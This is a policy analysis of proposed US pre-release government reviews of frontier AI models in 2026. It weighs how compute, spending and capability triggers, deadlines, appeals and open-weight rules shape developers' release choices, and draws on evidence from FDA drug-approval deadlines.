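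The chairs had come closer to mentioning restrictions in July, when the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) said American companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. In November, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) used almost the same sentence but replaced "restricted" with "proprietary". The chairs may have dropped the word because Fable and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by then, or the change may mean nothing.

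The dates also make the suspensions an unlikely cause. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap" in October 2025, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025), and the chairs opened their investigation in April 2026, both before the government suspended anything.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American open-weight models, a list of the AI models inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. If an American open-weight model were as good as the Chinese ones, customers would turn to it instead during a review, but they would still be using open weights.

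### Did anyone switch because of the suspensions?

No company is known to have said publicly it replaced an American model with an open-weight one because of the June restrictions. Shen reported that the shutdown led businesses around the world to reassess their dependence on American technology, and Z.AI's share price rose. Both reflect what people expected to happen, and are weaker evidence of switching than cancelled contracts would be.

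The companies that announced changes that summer cited cost and performance rather than the restrictions. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model based on Qwen, and its technology chief said that specialising an open model could produce capable AI at lower cost. The legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 and said it outperformed Fable 5 (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026). Harvey could not have used K3 during the restrictions, because Moonshot released it a week after GPT-5.6 became generally available.

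DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote on 6 July, five days after Fable returned, that the company's code reviewer sent easier work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model, and harder work to Fable, a closed one. In DoorDash's tests, this pair did better and cost less than the two Claude models the company had been using (ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*). For a customer that pairs models this way, holding back the closed model could even delay the adoption of the open one.

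Customers are more likely to respond to a suspension by keeping a second supplier than by leaving the first. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes one assessment of GLM-5.2's effect as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", and says the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised companies to consider export controls when they buy AI. The second supplier could be another closed developer, but with an open-weight model, a company can keep running its own copy whatever any government or developer does later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost at once. A customer that moves an embedded system during a suspension may therefore not move back when the suspension ends.

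### Telling price from review

If price is the main reason customers switch to open-weight models, those models should gain users before any restrictions begin, mostly for routine work, and keep gaining afterwards. If reviews are the reason, the gains should start when a review delays a closed model, be largest in the work that model does best, and partly reverse once it is on sale.

Most of the evidence is consistent with customers choosing open-weight models because they are cheaper. The growth in their use began in 2025, and customer support and document review don't need the strongest model. In July, the head of the software company Kong told Axios that the use of open weights had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. The suspension fell within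 that quarter, but neither executive mentioned it in their explanations.

The best remaining test would be to compare daily data on difficult coding tasks from before and after Fable's return in July. This could show whether users came back to Anthropic, but the comparison would be imperfect because Fable returned with stricter safeguards and Kimi K3 arrived two weeks later.

### Do open weights discourage investment?

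If customers move to open-weight models, closed developers may have less money to train the next generation. Dean Ball, who was by then working at OpenAI, made this argument in July. He called open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure".

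Stout replied that investment often survives when a product becomes a commodity. Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, and anyone can copy it, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing industry on it. These companies earn money from data, distribution and applications. He also argued that private companies supply open-source software without the state having to take over.

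He thinks Ball contradicts himself by claiming that frontier models are very valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment they need. But both claims can be true, because a frontier model can be worth a great deal to its users and still fail to repay its developer if a cheap copy arrives before the developer recovers the training cost. A customer who then chooses a free model saves money but contributes nothing toward the next frontier model. Linux is an imperfect comparison because no single company has to spend billions of dollars on each new version before selling anything.

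Stout is more convincing when he says that competition depends on the task. Citing the technology analyst Ben Thompson, he argues that the cost of finishing a piece of work matters most, and that closed developers can compete on efficiency. *Quantitative Analysis* reports, for example, that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so its cost advantage was smaller than its price per token suggested.

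Ball's argument about open weights and his earlier complaint about government delays both concern the few months when a new model earns most of its revenue. A review that holds back only closed models shortens that period and gives customers time to try free open-weight models, so it would add to whatever effect open weights have on investment. In the reply, Stout does not estimate how large that effect is. Leading developers kept releasing stronger closed models after open ones took the lead on OpenRouter, but they had probably committed much of the money for those models before then.

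## Can a review be designed to distort release choices less?

Regulators can reduce what developers gain by changing their releases to avoid a review. They can review companies instead of individual models, begin before a model is finished, and examine open-weight models as well as closed ones. Each of these changes has drawbacks. Regulators can also set a fixed deadline, which protects developers from long delays but may lead officials to do worse reviews.

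### Which changes are unwanted?

A regulator may welcome a staged rollout because it reveals faults while few people are exposed to them. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a preview with 50,000 users would produce about five cases, perhaps enough for the developer to notice and fix the fault. An open launch to 100 million people could produce 10,000 cases. But once the developer has fixed the faults, extending the preview only keeps the model from people who could use it.

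Whether a smaller model is an unwanted result depends on what the developer gave up. Leaving out hacking ability to avoid review makes the model safer, but distilling the same ability into a model with less training compute lowers the figure officials check without reducing the danger.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or keeps the model in-house, purely to avoid a review defeats the review's purpose. The model is just as dangerous, and officials lose the chance to examine it. Publishing is worse because nobody can reverse it.

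### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the trigger on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing. A developer can't avoid that trigger by making one model slightly smaller. They count only about five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a regulator would know which companies to watch.

Compute thresholds also encourage companies to avoid them. A rule has to specify whether the total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, repeat failed runs and try techniques that didn't work. A company near the threshold has reason to choose whichever method gives a lower total. Regulators who suspect this may then audit training runs, which takes up both sides' time without making any model safer.

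Developers can also try to stay under a spending threshold, as French firms do by stopping at 49 employees. But cutting a whole research budget would hurt a developer much more than shrinking one model, and the leading developers spend too much to get under any plausible limit. Small developers are a bigger problem, because a firm could cheaply distil a rival's model and publish something dangerous while spending far less than the threshold.

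Applying rules to a whole company also doesn't determine which of its models need a long review. If every release had to wait a month, Anthropic's cheapest model would wait as long as its most dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore allow some requirements to depend on the model.

### Measuring what a model can do

If a model's capabilities trigger review, rather than its training compute, developers have no incentive to stay under a compute threshold. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly have missed it.

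Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, unveiled in July 2026, would select models by capability. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. The phrase "could be modified" matters for open-weight models because users can fine-tune them. Developers would have to give the NSA the weights and the software needed to run the model at least 21 days before release, but they would not need the agency's approval.

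A trigger based on dangerous abilities is hard to write because somebody has to define those abilities first. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that regulation should help gather evidence on both questions. A trigger that depends on an agreed test could also miss a new kind of danger. Warner's bill would have a new board set the tests and revise them periodically, so a model that the rules don't cover when training starts might be covered by the time training ends.

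The penalty for withholding access may also be too low. It starts at $100,000 a day, about 0.2% of the $48 million a day that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI took in while GPT-5 was its leading model. If officials imposed only the minimum, skipping the 21 days would cost $2.1 million, which a leading developer might willingly pay.

### Letting duties rise gradually

In the worked example, a one-month review of every model above a threshold led developers to shrink models that would have earned between 75 and 110 units. A review that lasted longer for larger models could avoid this. Suppose the delay is zero for a model worth 75 and rises steadily to one month for a model worth 150, and the cost of testing rises with it. A model worth 100 is then delayed by ten days and still earns 88.7 units, so its developer has no reason to shrink it.

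The wait must rise slowly with model size, though, because if it reached a month at 110, a developer planning a model of that size would do better to stop at about 92. Officials might also be unable to keep to such a schedule, because setting up a secure test can take as long for a small model as for a large one.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, increases duties in steps, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

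| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Transparency report by launch; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, reports on risks from internal use |
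| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The totals include affiliates, so a developer can't stay in a lower tier by moving its research to a subsidiary. None of these duties requires a developer to wait for officials before a release, so developers should have less reason to avoid each step.

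The lowest tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still depends on training compute. The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to reach dangerous abilities with less compute, officials would need a new law to cover those models.

### Starting earlier and covering internal use

A review delays a launch most when it begins after the developer has finished everything else. If a one-month review overlaps with three weeks of the developer's own final tests, the launch is only nine days late, and the large model in the worked example keeps about 89 units instead of 68.

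However, officials would be testing a model that is still changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to detect. Officials would therefore need to test the final version too, at least briefly.

If the review covers internal use, a company can't avoid it by never selling the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would assess the risks of internal use as well as release and report at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

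This could also slow a company's safety work, since its engineers may need to use the model to find and fix its faults. Verifiers also have to learn what a company is running, and sometimes only its employees can tell them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, criticises the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections that were in the Great American AI Act, the broader draft it came from.

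### Publishing criteria and allowing appeals

A developer that doesn't know what officials want may hold back a model they would have accepted. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies is assigned to catch mistakes.

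The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a developer could plan its limited preview.

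The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another layer of assessment takes time, but calls the delay manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. Those contracts are also a weakness, because although the centres may be independent of Anthropic, they work for the Defense Department, which was in open dispute with the company earlier in the year.

Published criteria can also help companies avoid a rule. Nvidia, for example, designed chips to fit just under export limits. This is a stronger reason to keep the cyber benchmarks secret than to keep the partner criteria secret, because a utility that changes its practices to qualify as a partner has probably done what the government wanted.

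An appeal helps a developer only if it is quick. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to federal court.

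Anthropic had far less protection in June. But a provisional order could last more than twice as long as Fable's 19-day suspension, and a 45-day suspension at launch would cost about 44% of a model's revenue in the worked example. The bill would also make provisional orders the only power federal officials could use against imminent catastrophic risks from a frontier model. An administration might get around that limit by giving another reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign militaries that the Commerce Department cited in June.

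### Assessing open weights by risk

Exempting all open-weight models from review rewards developers for publishing weights, but reviewing them all strictly would stop harmless releases. Özcan and colleagues think a single rule would make little sense because some of the ten most-downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. They propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. For example, a regulator could allow the release of a small model after brief checks but require tests of fine-tuned versions of a model near the frontier.

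Each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A common standard would make it less profitable for a company to be less careful than its competitors.

But a standard affects only the developers who have to follow it. If American companies waited while Chinese ones published, customers could get an equally risky model elsewhere and the wait would protect nobody. Reviewers could allow for this by asking how much danger a model adds beyond that of models people can already download. The strictest assessment would then apply to the first open model with a new dangerous ability.

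The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction. Under it, releasing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new transparency report.

### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

A deadline limits how much a developer can lose. The 90-day review in the May draft of the executive order would have left the large model in the worked example worth only 23.6 units. But deadlines may also push officials into poor decisions, a risk researchers have studied closely in American drug approvals.

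Under the 1992 law that introduced company fees, the FDA has six months to review priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008, *New England Journal of Medicine*) compared drugs that the FDA approved within two months of a deadline with other drugs it approved. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

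KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the original results. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Daniel Carpenter published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*:

| Version | Severe problems, approved near a deadline | Severe problems, other drugs |
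|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. After the correction, drugs approved near a deadline were about three times as likely to have severe problems, down from more than four times. The corrected rates amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few more could change the result again.

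*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covered a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials in a hurry might neglect the last stage of a review, when they settle a drug's label and how to manage its risks. If so, the decision to approve may often have been right, but doctors were poorly warned about the drug's risks.

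*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, rejected the finding, arguing that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. It found no robust or statistically significant link after using cleaner data and including these variables. One possible confounder is how difficult a drug is to assess. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to be approved near the deadline and to cause problems later.

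*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This counts against the idea that the law made drugs less safe overall, but it doesn't test whether last-minute approvals were worse than others, so the harm to safety remains uncertain. Carpenter himself said nobody could point to one drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

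The American window for reviewing AI models is about a tenth as long as a standard drug review. The FDA has to decide whether to approve a drug, but under the executive order, a developer can release a model to trusted partners after 30 days even if officials have not finished testing it. This puts less pressure on officials to approve a model hastily, but makes it more likely that a half-tested model will be released. Warner's bill has the same gap. King & Spalding point out that it does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days.

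A better rule might pause the review period while officials wait for information from the developer, and allow one short extension if officials give a written reason. The developer could run a limited preview during the extension, which would bring in some revenue and give officials evidence from real use. But officials might start to take the extension every time. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about advisory committees, officials should also discuss safeguards and warnings to users early in the review period instead of in its last days.

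### Where the bills stand

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, had said on 1 July that Congress needed an AI framework before the end of the year (Whitford, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January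 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, displacing much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the broader Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower. A single national rule would at least prevent states from counting the same model's training compute in different ways.

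### Should there be a review at all?

Some critics object to government review, however well designed. NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, a statement from a technology trade group, calls for "permissionless innovation", in which the government restricts demonstrable harms by criminals who abuse AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration's "de facto licensing regime" seemed likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

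Drug regulation offers some support for this view. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the American drug law of 1962 had greatly slowed the introduction of new drugs without measurably improving safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*. Delaying an AI model could do similar harm if the model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker did.

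However, unlike most drugs, a model can harm people who never used it. Waiting for demonstrable harm is also a poor rule for open weights, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Even in medicine, delays can be worthwhile, as Grennan and Town found for heart stents.

Others want to go further and make approval mandatory. A voluntary review delays the companies that cooperate, which gives an advantage to those that don't. If every company had to wait, they would have little reason to avoid the review. Carpenter and Ezell's argument that a regulator with the power to refuse approval can insist on good tests also applies here. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would ban deployment by developers that don't comply with it, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation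 Act of 2025* (2025).

An American approval rule couldn't make Moonshot wait before publishing weights in China, so some rivals would still get ahead. Officials would also need a standard for what is safe enough, but they and the companies don't yet agree on how serious a single jailbreak is. Without that standard, mandatory approval would probably lead to unpredictable refusals, which give developers a strong reason to avoid review. Mandatory access with a firm deadline, as in Warner's bill, would treat developers more equally without the risk of unpredictable refusals. To let officials stop a dangerous release, Congress would have to add an emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's.
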